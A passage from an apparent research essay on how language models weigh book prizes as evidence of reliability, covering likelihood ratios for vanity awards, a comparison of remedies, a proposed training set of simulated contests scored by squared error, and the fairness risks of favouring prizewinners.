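The same reasoning gives a size for the discount. Suppose that honest judges would honour 40% of the reliable books entered and 10% of the unreliable ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. The organiser earns money from every winner, so it also honours half of the books that the judges rejected. It now honours 70% of the reliable books and 55% of the unreliable ones:

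likelihood ratio = 70% ÷ 55% = 1.27

A book that had a 50% chance of being reliable before winning now has a 56% chance afterwards, compared with 80% under the honest judges. The judges are as good as before, and the organiser never favours an unreliable book over a reliable one, but it has a reason to give too many awards. A model with evidence of the sticker sales should give the award correspondingly less weight, even if it also has evidence that the judges are respected experts.

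The evidence is mixed on whether models discount a signal because of the motive behind it. In the online shopping study, models treated a "Sponsored" label very differently from the shop's own endorsement. But the two small models that received hints from a "malicious actor" still moved slightly towards the suggested answers. Models may judge a signal well when the motive is labelled but badly when they have to infer it, as they usually must with a vanity award.

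### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who can use it | Cost | Can it separate selective prizes from bought ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore prestige | Anyone | One sentence | No |
| Facts about the award in the prompt | Anyone who has the facts | Research on each award | Possibly, but untested |
| Distillation against repetition | Anyone who can train the model | Under an hour for a small model | Only if the original model already does |
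| Balanced training data | Anyone who can train the model | Thousands of examples | No, it teaches the model to ignore a label |
| Removing the authority direction | Anyone with access to the model's activations | A small calculation during each answer | Probably not |
| Lateral reading | Any model with a search tool | Several searches for each award | Yes, if the facts are public |

Only the two remedies that supply facts about the award can fully correct how a model weighs prestige, and both require the model to use those facts properly. The small models that barely responded to a predictor's stated accuracy would probably make little use of them. Training could teach a model to use the facts, which would make lateral reading much more valuable.

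### A training set for awards

Training data could come from simulated contests. For each contest, a program would generate several hundred books, label each as reliable or unreliable, and simulate a competition. The number of entries, quality of judging and commercial incentives would vary between contests. The model would read a passage from one book, a description of its award and a factual claim, then state the probability that the claim is true. Selective prizes would mostly go to books with accurate claims, while vanity awards would go to whoever paid for them.

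The reward should depend on how accurate the stated probability is. A simple choice is to penalise the model by the square of its error:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

A model could be trained to estimate the probability that a claim is true, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If 80% of the claims from winners of a selective prize are true, an estimate of 80% gives an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for an estimate of 100% and 0.25 for 50%. If only half of the claims in books with a vanity award are true, the best estimate is 50%, which gives an average penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.34 for an estimate of 80%. Unlike rewarding the model for choosing one book over another, training with this penalty teaches it how much weight to give each award.

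In the training data, the meaning of an award name should change from one contest to the next, so that the "Silver Heron Prize" is selective in one and for sale in another. The model could then succeed only by using the description of how the award works. Some passages should say just "award-winning", which the model should learn to give little weight because the label covers good and bad awards alike. Others should include the trial reports behind a claim, so that the model learns to rely on direct evidence instead of prestige when it has both.

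Prizes are rare in real life, so designers will want to make them more common in the training data to give the model enough examples. As a side effect, the model will learn to trust books without a prize too little. If 40% of the reliable books in the data have a selective prize and 10% of the unreliable ones do, reliable books are still four times as likely to have the prize, but they are now only 0.67 times as likely to lack it (60% ÷ 90%). The model will therefore learn to lower its confidence in a book without the prize from 50% to 40%, compared with 49.6% in the earlier example, where the prize was rare. Adding many more books without prize labels, half of them reliable, would correct this.

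A model trained on simulated contests could misjudge real awards. Real judges may be much worse than simulated ones at recognising reliable books, and their skill surely differs between subjects. Developers would still need to fact-check a sample of real winners to set sensible values for the simulation and to test the trained model, and this would take the most work. But training on how contests work should carry over better than training on a list of good and bad awards.

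### What could go wrong

A model may still learn a list of prestigious awards. It already associates the Pulitzer with prestige from its ordinary training text, and examples with real award names would strengthen such associations. A list goes out of date when a prize lowers its standards or changes owner, and it doesn't cover new awards. A new organiser can also exploit it by choosing a name very close to a respected one. Changing the award names during training and checking the organiser each time both reduce the risk of relying on a list.

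Organisers will also adapt. If models respond to named judges and low acceptance rates, the organisers of a vanity award can invent both, and AI makes it easy to produce a convincing website with portraits of judges who don't exist. A model should therefore give more weight to facts that are hard to fake. A mention of the prize on a judge's university page is better evidence than her name on the organiser's site, and newspaper reports of the award from ten years ago are better evidence than the organiser's claim that it is ten years old. None of this is proof, because a determined fraudster could fake some of it.

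Good books without prizes could be the most disadvantaged. Only publishers can enter books for the National Book Awards, small presses may not be able to afford many entry fees, and most reliable books never win a prize. A chatbot that weighs prizes correctly treats the lack of a rare prize as almost irrelevant, but it can still be unfair if it always cites the source more likely to be right. If a prizewinner has a 66% chance of being right each time it disagrees with a book without a prize, the chatbot will always cite the prizewinner, even though the other book is right about a third of the time.

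Jinadu and colleagues warn that models may also add to the Matthew effect, in which people who already have recognition receive more of it. Song and colleagues are concerned that a model's selections may end up in the training data for later models and strengthen the same preference. A chatbot can limit the harm by telling the user that the two books disagree, what each one claims, and that there is only a weak reason to prefer the prizewinner.
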